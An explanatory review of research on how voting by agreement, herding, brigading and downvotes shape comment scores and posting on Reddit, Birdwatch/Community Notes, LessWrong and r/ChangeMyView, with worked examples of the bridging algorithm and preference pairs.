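Birdwatch, which Twitter launched as a pilot in 2021, let volunteers flag tweets as misleading, write notes explaining why, and rate one another's notes. Twitter published the ratings with a pseudonym for each rater, so researchers could study how individuals rated particular notes. This helps separate agreement from quality. If Democrats find a note helpful and Republicans don't, the quality of the writing can't fully explain the difference, because both groups read the same words.

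Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) used these data in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* and found that users' partisanship predicted their judgements far better than the content of the tweets and notes did. Martel (2024), in a review of this and related work, writes that participants in such programs are more likely to flag posts from the other party and to rate their own side's fact-checks as high-quality.

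Partisan flagging can be accurate. Allen and her co-authors asked professional fact-checkers to assess 57 tweets that Birdwatch users had flagged as misleading. According to MIT Sloan, 86% of the tweets were also rated misleading by at least one fact-checker. The standard is lenient and the sample is small, but the result suggests that many users were looking for errors on the other side and finding real ones. Martel sees partisanship as a useful incentive to check facts at all.

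Such users can still be biased in which posts they leave unchecked. A volunteer who checks only Republican tweets might never make a mistake, but would not flag a Democrat who posts the same falsehood. Martel notes that crowds of ordinary people can identify misinformation quite accurately, and that partisan motives are a particular threat when people choose what to check.

Redditors also choose what to vote on. A partisan might downvote only bad comments but read her opponents' comments more closely, so bad comments from her own side keep their scores. Dissenting comments could therefore receive excess downvotes even if nobody downvoted a good comment. Birdwatch ratings of notes are better evidence of voting by agreement than Birdwatch flags, but raters still choose which notes to rate. Birdwatch also attracted volunteers who wanted to police political claims, and who may be more partisan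 than someone voting on a cooking tip.

### Asking voters to set agreement aside

If people vote by agreement out of habit, a clear instruction might change what they do. Members of the subreddit r/unpopularopinion have an unusual instruction to upvote well-written opinions that are unpopular or controversial, and to downvote opinions that are popular or badly written. When Eom and colleagues studied the subreddit in early 2019, it had more than 400,000 subscribers and about 18,000 comments a day.

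Some members followed the rule, at least in part. One high-school student upvoted posts he disagreed with if they were reasonably well written and not just hateful, but he did not downvote popular opinions, as the rule also required. He complained that other members couldn't resist downvoting what they disagreed with. The Canadian student who usually upvoted opinions he shared did not know about the rule, so his habits are weak evidence of whether people obey it.

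Many other voters probably didn't know about it either. Reddit's older desktop design showed a reminder when the pointer rested on a voting arrow, but the redesigned site and the mobile app did not. Posts that did well also reached Reddit's general front page, where people from outside the subreddit voted on them as they would on anything else. Moderators could not enforce the rule because they couldn't see who had voted which way. They eventually had an automated account post the instruction under every new post, which Eom and colleagues thought helped somewhat.

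Violations of the rule are also hard to see. In a survey of the subreddit, 76.7% of members were male and about 74% were under 25. A young man might upvote a complaint about feminism both because he agrees with it and because he sincerely believes that society rejects it, in which case he is following the rule and voting by agreement at the same time.

Eom and colleagues did not count votes, so they can't show how much the instruction changed voting. Comparing scores before and after the automated reminders began would have been more informative.

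Since 2022, readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have been able to vote separately on how much they value a comment and on whether they agree with it. The site orders comments by the first vote, and only that vote affects the author's karma. A reader can therefore reward a careful argument even if she rejects its conclusion. One early comment stood at +8 for value and −9 for agreement, a difference that a single score would hide.

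Members disagreed about whether this was an improvement. Some found it tiring to make two judgements about every comment, and others doubted that anyone could keep them apart. One objected to the aim because he recommended comments partly for being right, and he wanted the ranking to reflect that. His objection has some merit, since a correct answer to a factual question is more useful than an eloquent wrong one. Readers who know the subject should therefore let agreement influence their votes. Voting by agreement does more harm where the crowd is wrong or where nobody knows the answer.

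The two scores tend to rise together. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted the same system, comments with high agreement usually have high karma too. A careful estimate of the correlation is hard to find for either site, and even a precise one would be hard to interpret, since readers may overrate comments they agree with, or comments may attract both agreement and approval by being true.

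Popularity alone can also produce a correlation between approval and agreement scores. Suppose that 60% of each comment's voters approve of it and 60% agree with it, and that the two votes are unrelated. A comment with 10 voters would typically score about +2 on each measure, and one with 100 voters about +20. Across many comments with different numbers of voters, the two scores would be strongly correlated, even though agreement had no influence on approval. Checking for this requires individual readers' votes, or at least the proportion of positive votes on each comment.

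### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

On Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) called Birdwatch until 2022, volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note needs more than a simple majority of ratings to be shown to ordinary readers. The software selects notes that are approved by people who usually disagree with one another. This approach, called bridging, has also attracted interest as a way to train AI models.

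A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. One can picture the ratings as a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty because most people have rated only a few notes. The software uses matrix factorization, which means that it assigns a few numbers to each row and each column and adjusts them until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. In the basic model, the predicted rating by user u of note n is

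r(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The term μ is a baseline common to all ratings. The rater's intercept, i_u, accounts for how generous or strict the rater is. The viewpoint terms are f_u for the rater and f_n for the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note's intercept, i_n, measures how much raters like the note beyond what their viewpoints explain.

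The software estimates the viewpoint terms from patterns in the ratings, such as two groups of raters who repeatedly approve of different notes. It does this without data on who is liberal or conservative, but in practice the resulting scale tends to resemble the division between left and right.

Consider 100 raters, of whom 90 have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic short, set μ at 0.3 and every rater's intercept at zero. All 90 raters in the large camp find note A helpful, and nobody in the small camp does. Fitting the average rating in each camp gives two equations:

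0.3 + i_A + f_A = 1 and 0.3 + i_A − f_A = 0.

Adding the two equations for note A gives i_A = 0.2, so f_A = 0.5. Note B is helpful to 72 of the 90 people in the larger camp and 7 of the 10 in the smaller one, so the camps' averages are 0.8 and 0.7. The same method gives i_B = 0.45 and f_B = 0.05.

| Note | Large camp (90 raters) | Small camp (10 raters) | All raters | Viewpoint term | Intercept |
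|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 79% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A majority vote would put note A first. The basic published model requires an intercept of about 0.4 to show a note, so readers would see only note B. The large camp's unanimous support isn't enough for note A to reach that threshold because each camp in this example has equal weight, regardless of its size.

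The real software also penalises large numbers, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoint terms. This matters when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose only the large camp has rated note C, and everyone in it found the note helpful. Many combinations of intercept and viewpoint term would add up to the required 0.7. The one with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.12 and a viewpoint term of about 0.58. The software therefore attributes one camp's approval mostly to viewpoint until people from the other camp approve too. X has since added further models and checks, but separating the intercept from viewpoint is still the core of the method.

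The obvious drawback is delay, because a note has to wait for enough ratings from people with different viewpoints, and by then many of the post's readers may have moved on. Most proposed notes never qualify. Some are bad, but an accurate note can also fail if one camp rejects an inconvenient fact. Note A in the example could be entirely true.

The intercept therefore measures approval across viewpoints, which is a useful clue to quality but not the same as quality. Both camps may like a note because it fits a belief they share, or dislike one that is correct. The basic model also has only one viewpoint scale, so it can miss disagreements that don't follow the main political division.

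An advantage of bridging for research on voting by agreement is that it works on ordinary ratings, without copied texts or an independent judge of quality. But it requires knowing who cast each vote, and Reddit doesn't make that public.

### How much the wording matters

Another approach is to measure how strongly features of the writing affect scores. If rudeness and unclear writing lower scores only slightly, they can't explain much of a dissenting comment's low score. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits to see what made a post more likely to receive a high score or an award from another user.

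Posts that invited broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Clearer writing raised the odds by about 40% for each standard deviation, a measure of how much posts typically vary. Posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds. Tentative language also lowered the odds. Toxicity lowered the chance of a high score by only about 5%.

Odds differ from probabilities, so these effects are somewhat smaller than they sound. If a post starts with a 10% chance of a high score, its odds are 1 to 9. Increasing the odds by 43% raises that chance to about 13.7%, and increasing them by 40% raises it to about 13.5%. These are still substantial gains for a change in presentation.

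They also strengthen one of the innocent explanations for Efstratiou's finding that partisans who also took part in r/ChangeMyView scored slightly lower in their home communities. Those users wrote less readable and less confident comments, and Goyal and colleagues found that voters punished both habits. Rudeness looks like a weaker explanation for low scores, at least on average. But the averages cover posts in 100 very different subreddits, and an insult in a political argument may lower a comment's score far more.

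Goyal and colleagues compared posts while controlling for the author's reputation and activity, the time of posting and the community. Newcomers, for example, had about 6% lower odds of a high score, so ignoring experience would confuse the effect of inexperience with that of bad writing. The researchers describe their estimates as causal, which requires the strong assumption that nothing beyond the factors they controlled for affects both the wording and the score.

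A post's stance is not among the factors listed as held constant, and it could break the assumption. People who expect disagreement may hedge more, and voters may then downvote them for their conclusions. The estimated penalty for tentative language would then include some of the penalty for dissent. A researcher studying dissent could make the opposite mistake by comparing only equally confident comments, which would leave out any harm the crowd does by making dissenters nervous. The right comparison depends on whether the researcher wants to know how voters treat a finished comment or how much a hostile community harms a dissenter overall.

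### What share of the gap is due to dissent

Nobody has established how much of a dissenting comment's lower score on Reddit comes from the dissent itself. The copied Amazon reviews make it implausible that dissent has no effect on how people rate book reviews, and the Birdwatch ratings do the same for political fact-checks, but neither gives a percentage that applies to Reddit comments. Wording also affects scores enough that attributing a whole gap to disagreement would be a mistake.

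The share of a score gap that comes from disagreement rather than quality may vary between communities. Suppose 20 members of a subreddit vote by agreement, and the other members' votes give the popular side's comments an 8-point advantage because they are better written. If 12 of the 20 hold the prevailing view, they add 4 points to a comment that supports it and take 4 from one that opposes it. That adds 8 points to the gap, so disagreement accounts for half of the total of 16. If 18 of the 20 hold the prevailing view, their votes add 32 points, and disagreement accounts for 80% of a total of 40, even though the voters are no more partisan and the quality of the comments is the same. A figure measured in a divided forum such as r/politics in 2016 would therefore probably be too low for r/The_Donald.

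## How early votes spread and how downvoted users respond

The examples so far assume that everyone sees a comment and votes on it independently. On a real site, the first few votes change who sees the comment, and may also change how later readers judge it and what its author posts next. Even a slight dislike of dissent among early voters could therefore do a lot of harm, unless later voters offset it.

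### What a single false vote does

A comment that gets early upvotes often ends up with a high score, but that may be because it is a good comment. Researchers can get around this problem by casting votes at random, so that good and bad comments are equally likely to receive them. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) points out that ordinary voting data also make it hard to separate the effect of a comment's position on the page from the influence of earlier votes, because comments near the top usually have high scores too.

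In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site that resembled Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a false upvote, a false downvote or neither. A false upvote made the next person who saw the comment 32% more likely to upvote it, so if 50 of every 1,000 such readers would normally have upvoted, 66 would after a false upvote. Comments given a false upvote had final ratings 25% higher on average, and MIT News reports that they were 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating. Researchers call this influence of earlier votes on later ones herding.

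False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also attracted extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and in the long run the two roughly cancelled out.

Glenski and Weninger (2016) note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site listed comments by time rather than by score. A false vote therefore couldn't move a comment up the page, so readers must have been reacting to the displayed score.

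The false upvotes might have attracted people who upvote everything, without changing anyone's judgement. The researchers could check this because they saw the same users vote many times. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post on his website, Taylor (2013) says they found little evidence that the false votes attracted different types of voters. They did find that the share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, and concluded that people's opinions of the comments had changed. The experiment doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about the subject of a comment, such as taxes.

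Herding also depended on the topic. Upvotes spread in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, information technology, general news or "fun". Duncan Watts, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that the different effects of false upvotes and downvotes would make more sense if the site's users were generally positive. He described the corrections as the work of "friends".

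An unfair downvote gets corrected only if enough later readers think it is unfair. Most comments on a friendly site probably have plenty of such readers, but a comment defending gun control in a forum for gun enthusiasts may have very few. The experiment averaged over comments of all kinds, so its reassuring result about downvotes may not apply to dissenting comments.

### Random votes on Reddit

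Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with new comments under posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

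| Experiment | Items | Effect of a false upvote on the average final score | Effect of a false downvote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comments on a news site, Muchnik and colleagues | 101,281 | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Reddit posts, Glenski and Weninger | 93,019 | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Reddit comments, Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 | No significant effect | −37.4% |

Most comments never received any votes, and a few very popular ones had a huge influence on the average score. False downvotes lowered that average by a third, mainly by making comments less likely to become very popular, so the typical comment did not lose a third of its points. Downvoted comments were 46.6% less likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000, while upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely to. False upvotes on comments did not significantly raise the average, but tests that compare whole distributions, and are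 less sensitive to a few huge scores, did detect a difference.

The comment results may be unreliable. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or no vote, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments respectively, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Either the assignment did not work as described or some comments dropped out of the data, and if they dropped out for reasons related to the votes, the comparison could be misleading. The three groups of posts were nearly equal in size, so the results for posts deserve more trust.

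The experiments may disagree about downvotes because Reddit sorts by votes. Glenski and Weninger say its default order favours comments with the highest ratio of upvotes to downvotes. If a comment has only its author's automatic upvote, one downvote cuts its share of upvotes from 100% to 50%. If it has 19 upvotes and one downvote, another downvote lowers the share only from 95% to about 90%. Reddit also showed only the top 200 comments by default, so a single early downvote could hide a comment in a large discussion. The researchers suspected that this explained the large drop, but they couldn't test it because they hadn't recorded the comments' positions.

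The timing of the effects fits this explanation fairly well. False votes on posts had similar effects whether they came immediately or an hour later. On comments, later votes had weaker effects, and an upvote cast after an hour made no clear difference.

Reddit also has fewer of the "friends" who might correct an unfair downvote. More than 99.9% of the comments Glenski and Weninger examined were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before. Reddit users don't seem to notice herding much. In a survey the researchers cite, users said social influence had little effect on how they voted.

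Greater visibility normally raises a comment's score because most votes on Reddit are upvotes, but it may lower the score of a dissenting comment. If 60 of every 100 voters upvote a comment and the rest downvote it, another 100 voters add 20 points to its score. If only 40 upvote it, another 100 voters subtract 20. Hiding the second comment means fewer people read it, but it also limits how far the score falls. A comment that sits at −6 after Reddit collapses it might have fallen to −60 in full view, so the final score of a collapsed comment is a poor measure of how much the community disliked it.

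A site could avoid the visibility problem by showing comments in random order. In an experiment described by Glenski and Weninger, Lerman and Hogg asked people to rate posts under several ordering systems. Random order gave the least biased ratings, but it could show people a lot of dull posts. Ordering by popularity produced inconsistent results because small differences in early votes changed which posts did well.

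### Downvotes from outside the community

Neither experiment tested what Reddit users call brigading, in which people from elsewhere arrive together to vote down a comment or a whole discussion. If one vote can affect how well a comment does, a coordinated group should have a much larger effect, especially early on. Aral, one of the researchers on the news-site experiment, warned that political operatives and marketers could exploit herding to make things look more popular than they are.

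A comment with 14 upvotes and 4 downvotes from regular members of a subreddit has a score of +10. If 25 outsiders follow a link and downvote it, its score falls to −15 and Reddit may collapse it. Members who would have upvoted it are then less likely to see it. Anyone who later uses the score to judge what the community believes will get it wrong, because most of the voters were outsiders.

Random votes are also harder for a site to detect than organized ones. Vote manipulators commonly target a particular author, subreddit or type of content. Glenski and Weninger's program didn't, so they were confident that Reddit had counted its votes. A brigade does have such a target, so Reddit may discount some of its votes, but how many is unknown.

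Brigading may also do harm after the outsiders leave. The people Magu and colleagues interviewed about gun politics already held back for fear of downvotes, and a commenter at −15 can't tell whether the votes came from regular members or outsiders. She may conclude that the community rejects her view even if many members would have welcomed it.

### What people post after losing karma

Downvotes could drive people away, and their opinions with them. Deolankar, Fong and Sriram tested this in *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation*, a paper accepted by the *Journal of Marketing Research*. They followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 subreddits (Dolan, 2026, *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*).

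The researchers relied on people's tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A user whose karma falls from 101 to 99 is more likely to notice than one whose karma falls from 102 to 100, although both lose two points. If the two users are otherwise similar, a difference in what they do next probably comes from noticing the loss. Comparing people who get many downvotes with people who get few would not isolate this effect, because someone who enjoys arguments may both attract downvotes and post a lot.

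Users who had a noticeable loss of karma were more likely to post again. They tended to keep posting more until their karma recovered, which suggests they were trying to repair their reputations. They kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them and also tried new ones. This agrees with Efstratiou's finding that users of r/ChangeMyView rarely moved elsewhere right after a run of downvotes.

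These results suggest that downvotes don't drive people off Reddit, but they are less informative about dissent. A user who loses two points for a bad joke counts the same as one who loses them for contradicting the majority. It is also easier to regain karma by agreeing with popular opinions or posting pet photos than by defending an unpopular opinion, so a downvoted dissenter could post more often while dissenting less.

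The researchers tested tone separately, using Google's language software to identify the topics in each comment and measure how intensely the author wrote about them. According to *Tuning the tension*, a University of Michigan press release about an earlier version of the paper, they compared comments whose scores fell from positive to negative with comments by the same user whose scores fell without changing sign. When an intense comment dropped below zero, its author tended to write less intensely the next time they mentioned the topic. Positive feedback had no equivalent moderating effect.

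Comparing each user's comments with one another is sensible, because a calmer comment often follows an unusually angry one anyway. But the analysis only includes people who return to the topic. Suppose two people write furious comments about rent control, and voters push both comments' scores below zero. One later makes the same argument politely, and the other never mentions rent control again. Only the first can contribute to the finding about tone. The second may look undeterred because he now posts twice as often about football.

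### Why an earlier study found worse comments

A decade earlier, *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) reported gloomier results from 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. Users whose comments were badly received went on to write more, but their later comments were worse, and they were more likely to downvote other people. Praise did not make people write more or better. Users who received no feedback were the most likely to leave.

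To separate the effect of votes from the effect of writing quality, the researchers trained a program to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone. They then paired users whose comments had almost identical predicted shares but very different actual votes. They also matched the users on how much they had written and how well their earlier comments had done, then compared the next three comments each user wrote.

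The program's predictions are meant to measure text quality. On a sample of 171 comments, they explained 25% of the variation in paid readers' judgements, while the actual votes explained 12%. But the program learned from votes, so it also learned which words the community liked. In this respect it resembles the reward models used to train AI assistants. If Breitbart's readers routinely downvoted comments that praised Democrats, the program could give lower scores to a commenter who began praising Democrats, even if the writing was no worse. Some of the measured decline in quality may therefore reflect more dissent.

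Cheng and colleagues also defined "badly received" broadly. Among comments with at least ten votes, they used the quarter with the lowest share of upvotes on each site. The cut-off was 73% upvotes on CNN but 96% on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote belonged to the negative group, even though its author might not have felt punished. The researchers used relative cut-offs because a share of upvotes that is normal on one site may be disappointing on another.

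Both studies found that people post more after downvotes. Their findings about those later posts may conflict less than they seem to, because a calmer comment isn't necessarily a better one. The studies also made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared people who received bad votes with people who received good ones, while the Reddit researchers compared more and less noticeable losses of karma. And Reddit displays a user's karma publicly, which gives people a reputation to protect.

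Other research mostly supports the idea that being ignored is worse than being criticised. *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation* (Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, 2023) found that reviewers on a restaurant review site were more likely to stay if they received negative feedback than if they received no feedback. *Any feedback is welcome*, another study of an online review platform, found that negative feedback also led to better and more frequent reviews than no feedback did. But *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation* (Yang, 2020) found that people whose questions were downvoted became less likely to ask or answer again, though those who continued wrote more. People can take a question elsewhere, so they have less reason to come back than people in an argument do.

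### Comments that nobody writes

All of these studies start with people who have already posted, so they miss anyone who expects a hostile reception and keeps quiet. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to share an opinion when they thought most of the community disagreed, an effect known as the spiral of silence. Reddit's pseudonyms did not remove this reluctance. People were more willing to share minority opinions in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing in communities that removed more content.

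The survey measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. It also can't show that diversity or lighter moderation made people bolder, since communities that tolerate disagreement may attract both bolder people and more varied opinions.

Researchers at Northwestern University studied how Reddit users wrote among allies and in mixed subreddits from 2006 to 2022. According to Holistic News' *The Invisible Rules of Online Politics*, left-leaning users used about as much moral language in both settings, while right-leaning users wrote more cautiously in mixed subreddits, with fewer references to good, evil and justice. The study measured the words in comments people posted, so it can't show how many conservatives or liberals read a discussion and decided to say nothing, although the article's headline says it will reveal who stays silent.

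The result for conservatives is still useful because it shows that a milder tone doesn't require a change of opinion. A conservative who writes forcefully in r/Conservative and carefully in a mixed forum could hold the same views in both, and may just be adjusting to his audience.

### Removing the downvote

If downvotes punish dissent, a site could remove them and keep upvotes. YouTube has hidden its dislike counts, Amazon and TripAdvisor have dropped downvotes on reviews, and some subreddits have rules against downvoting. Removing downvotes would make brigading harder, but it wouldn't stop voters from rewarding agreement. If 100 voters split 70 to 30 and all vote by agreement, a comment for the prevailing view gets 70 points and an equally good dissenting one gets 30. The dissenting comment avoids a negative score but still appears lower on the page.

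Removing downvotes could also leave some dissenters with no votes at all. Cheng and colleagues found that users who received no votes were the most likely to leave, and for this reason *Any feedback is welcome* argues against removing the downvote button. But the users who already receive no votes may include many newcomers who were never going to stay, so they may differ from dissenters who would receive none if downvotes were removed.

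Studies of communities that hid or disabled downvotes have found mixed results. *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, a draft paper about Reddit, found that hiding the button reduced commenting. Comments became both less negative and less positive, with no apparent change in overall sentiment. Hiding the button may be a weak test if readers can still downvote from an app that ignores the subreddit's design. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) found that a restaurant review site got fewer but better reviews after it disabled downvotes completely.

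That last result need not contradict the earlier finding that criticised reviewers were more likely to stay than ignored ones. The earlier study compared people under the same rules, whereas abolishing downvotes changes the rules for everyone, including people who would never have received one, and may change who writes in the first place. Neither result transfers easily to r/politics, because restaurant reviews rarely face an organized political majority.

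The evidence closest to political discussion comes from Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues' study of political subreddits. They used difference-in-differences models, which compare how much two groups change over the same period. For example, if demagogic language rose by 5 points in subreddits that changed their voting rules and by 2 points in subreddits that didn't, the method would attribute the 3-point difference to the rule change. This works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is a demanding assumption in political forums, where an election or a scandal can affect one side far more than the other. They found that discussion was most demagogic where there was no voting, which is a reason to hesitate before abolishing votes entirely. It isn't evidence for keeping downvotes in particular, since a site can have upvotes alone.

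### Does a softer tone mean a changed mind?

The Reddit researchers think their results reflect people managing their reputations, according to an abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). If that is right, a softer tone is weak evidence of a changed opinion. If someone writes "this policy is a disgrace" and later "I have some concerns about this policy", the software would record lower intensity whether they had been persuaded or had learned how to object without losing karma.

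It would be good if a dissenter learned to object politely, because she would keep her view and more people would listen to it. It would be worse if she hedged so heavily that readers no longer noticed she disagreed, or if she started saying what voters wanted to hear. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers asked whether a site where everyone moves towards moderate opinions would also be an echo chamber. They also left open whether their findings apply to politics and religion, where people are more attached to their opinions and may be less willing to change them for karma.

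To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to label both the position and the tone of people's comments, and ask them privately what they believed before and after the votes, which nobody does on most of Reddit. If private opinions stayed the same while public comments moved towards the majority, downvotes would be making people conform without persuading them.

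## Upvotes and deltas on r/ChangeMyView

When someone writes more softly after a downvote, it's hard to tell whether they have changed their mind. Under the rules of the debate forum r/ChangeMyView, people are supposed to say when their view changes, so researchers can compare what voters liked with what persuaded someone.

### What the rules ask for

In *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) list the forum's rules at the time. Posters had to hold the view themselves, be open to changing it, explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, and be available to reply within three hours. Anyone who answered a post directly had to challenge at least one aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. The rules also banned rudeness and accusing the poster of being unwilling to change.

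Users whose view has changed "in some way" are supposed to award a delta. They reply to the comment with the character Δ and explain how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. Any reader can give a delta, but researchers often count only those from the original poster. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) did this, and many later researchers have reused its data.

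Few comments earn a delta. *The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) found that 38,165 of 3,690,687 comments on posts about social and political issues, about 1%, had earned one. But 44% of the 46,046 posts had at least one comment with a delta.

The rules also affect what a vote means. Direct replies have to oppose the poster, but if most readers already reject the poster's view, such a reply expresses the majority opinion, and people who vote by agreement will upvote it. Many of the upvotes may come from bystanders who agreed with the reply all along, whereas the delta usually comes from someone who disagreed with it before reading it.

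### An invented thread

Suppose a poster argues that her city should abolish bus fares because they keep poor people from getting to work, and most readers disagree. The first reply arrives within minutes: "Nothing is free. You want people who never take the bus to pay for it." It gets 85 upvotes and 15 downvotes, for a score of +70.

A second reply comes five hours later. The commenter agrees that fares hurt poor riders, but points out that fares in this city fund the night buses that shift workers depend on, and suggests a cheap pass for people on low incomes. Only ten people vote on the reply, eight up and two down, for a score of +6.

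The poster gives her delta to the second reply, explaining that she still wants cheaper travel for poor people but no longer wants to abolish fares for everyone. The first reply raised the cost to taxpayers, which she had already considered before posting. Most of the voters already knew about that cost too, but they liked seeing the point made.

A developer who turned these replies into a preference pair would mark the first as preferred if they used scores and the second if they used deltas. The scores exaggerate the difference in popularity, since 85% of voters upvoted the first reply and 80% upvoted the second. The 64-point gap exists mostly because the second reply was posted late. Some people who upvoted the first reply may also have been undecided until it persuaded them, which the score can't show.

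### How closely scores follow deltas

Some researchers treat a comment's score as a measure of how well it is argued. *Changing Views* (2019) describes karma this way, and in *Is This Post Persuasive?*, Wei, Liu and Li (2016) ranked arguments by score rather than by deltas. Their choice was sensible because only 0.5% of the comments in their data had a delta, and a good argument can fail to persuade one particular person.

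Wei and his co-authors studied 1,785 threads from January 2014 to January 2015, each with more than 100 comments. Of the comments with deltas, 78.7% scored above the median for their thread, which the researchers took as evidence that deltas and scores are related.

The median was easy to beat, though. Across the whole dataset, 42% of comments had only their starting score of 1 and around 15% scored lower, so in a thread with that distribution, a comment could beat the median with one extra upvote.

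A high score was also a poor guide to whether a comment had won a delta. Threads with at least one delta averaged 2.3 deltas. The average thread had about 210 comments, so up to 105 could score above the median, and fewer than two of those would have a delta.

The relationship that does exist between upvotes and deltas may have little to do with good arguments, because other factors, such as commenting early, help a comment win both. Wei and colleagues found that earlier comments generally scored higher, and that those posted after the first 30 averaged less than 1. Early commenters also win more deltas. In discussions that eventually attracted ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, and that coming early still helped among first-time participants in the forum.

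Votes and deltas may also influence each other. Reddit ranks upvoted replies higher, where the poster is more likely to see them, and later voters can see that a comment has already convinced the poster. Nobody has measured either effect on this forum by assigning votes at random.

Wei and his co-authors also tried to predict which of a thread's first ten comments would end up with the highest scores. On a measure where a perfect ranking gets 1, random guessing got 0.258 for the top place, ranking comments by order of arrival got 0.460, and ranking them by features of the argument, such as its originality and its share of argumentative sentences, got 0.475. Arrival order was therefore almost as useful as these features, which the researchers admitted were crude. Combining everything raised the result to only 0.521.

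Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared deltas and scores more directly, using 5.8 million replies. They grouped words and phrases that tend to appear together into six patterns of argument, then checked how often comments dominated by each pattern earned deltas and how highly they scored. On average, a comment had a 1.35% chance of a delta and a score of 2.84.

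| Main pattern in the comment | Change in the chance of a delta | Change in score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questioning relevance or assumptions | −19.4% | −0.10 |
| Definitions and clarity | −18.5% | −0.14 |
| Deduction and certainty | −20.2% | −0.24 |
| Causes and examples | +23.0% | +0.19 |
| Induction and probability | +15.4% | −0.01 |
| Personal experience | +19.7% | +0.29 |

Posters and voters mostly liked the same kinds of argument, but arguments from probability won more deltas than average and no extra upvotes. Arguments from personal experience did best with voters, while those from causes and examples did best with posters. In discussions about religion, music and art, causal arguments had a 20.8% better chance of a delta but no significant advantage in score.

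These are averages for kinds of argument, so they don't show that the same comments won both upvotes and deltas. Posters and voters could both like personal stories but prefer different ones. The "personal" pattern also includes the phrase "definitely agree", so some of its extra upvotes may have gone to comments that agreed with someone.

Research on concessions suggests that onlookers may find different things persuasive than the person being argued with. Musi and colleagues define a concession as accepting a point before making a contrasting one, as in "I agree with you that the quality of the movie matters, but..." They found concessions about equally often in r/ChangeMyView comments that won deltas and in similar comments that didn't. In a preliminary analysis of Yahoo News comments, however, concessions were more common in those that outside readers had labelled as persuasive. Onlookers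 may see a concession as fair-minded even when it doesn't persuade the opponent, but the comparison is loose because it involves two different sites and a program that was only moderately good at finding concessions.

### What persuades the poster

A delta may show only that the poster was easy to persuade. To reduce this problem, Tan and colleagues compared arguments made to the same person about the same view. For each challenger who won a delta, they found another in the same discussion who didn't, choosing the one whose first reply was most similar in vocabulary. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in two replies, leaving out very common words such as "the", the similarity is

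J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two replies with 40 such words each, 10 of them shared, have a similarity of 10/70, or about 0.14. By matching on words, the researchers tried to pair arguments that made similar claims. They also required at least ten challengers in the discussion and at least three unsuccessful attempts before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen some of them. This gave them 3,456 pairs for developing their methods and 807 for a final test.

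The best clue to which reply had won was how much its wording overlapped with the original post. For a reply A and a post O, the most informative measure was |A ∩ O| / |A|, the share of the reply's distinct words that also appeared in the post. Winning replies had a lower share of overlapping words about the subject, but a higher share of overlapping function words. One plausible reason is that they brought in information or a perspective that the poster hadn't considered, as the reply about night buses does in the invented thread.

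A program using only measures of this kind picked the winner in 65.1% of the test pairs, compared with 59.6% for a standard method based on which words the replies contained and 50% for guessing. Even with the poster and the topic held constant, the program was wrong about roughly a third of the pairs, and Tan and colleagues did not claim that any of the features caused persuasion.

Winning replies were also longer, used calmer words and included more links. They contained more hedges, such as "maybe", though perhaps only because they were longer. In Goyal and colleagues' study of 100 subreddits, tentative language made posts less likely to score well. If hedging does help persuade someone who disagrees, it could help win deltas but lower scores. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study covered posts and the other covered replies.

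Challengers were more likely to win a delta if they exchanged a few comments with the poster, but they had almost no chance after five rounds. None of the 129 challengers who wrote six or more replies in such an exchange won one. The researchers suggest that a short exchange may show that the poster is interested, while a long one may mean that the challenger isn't persuading them.

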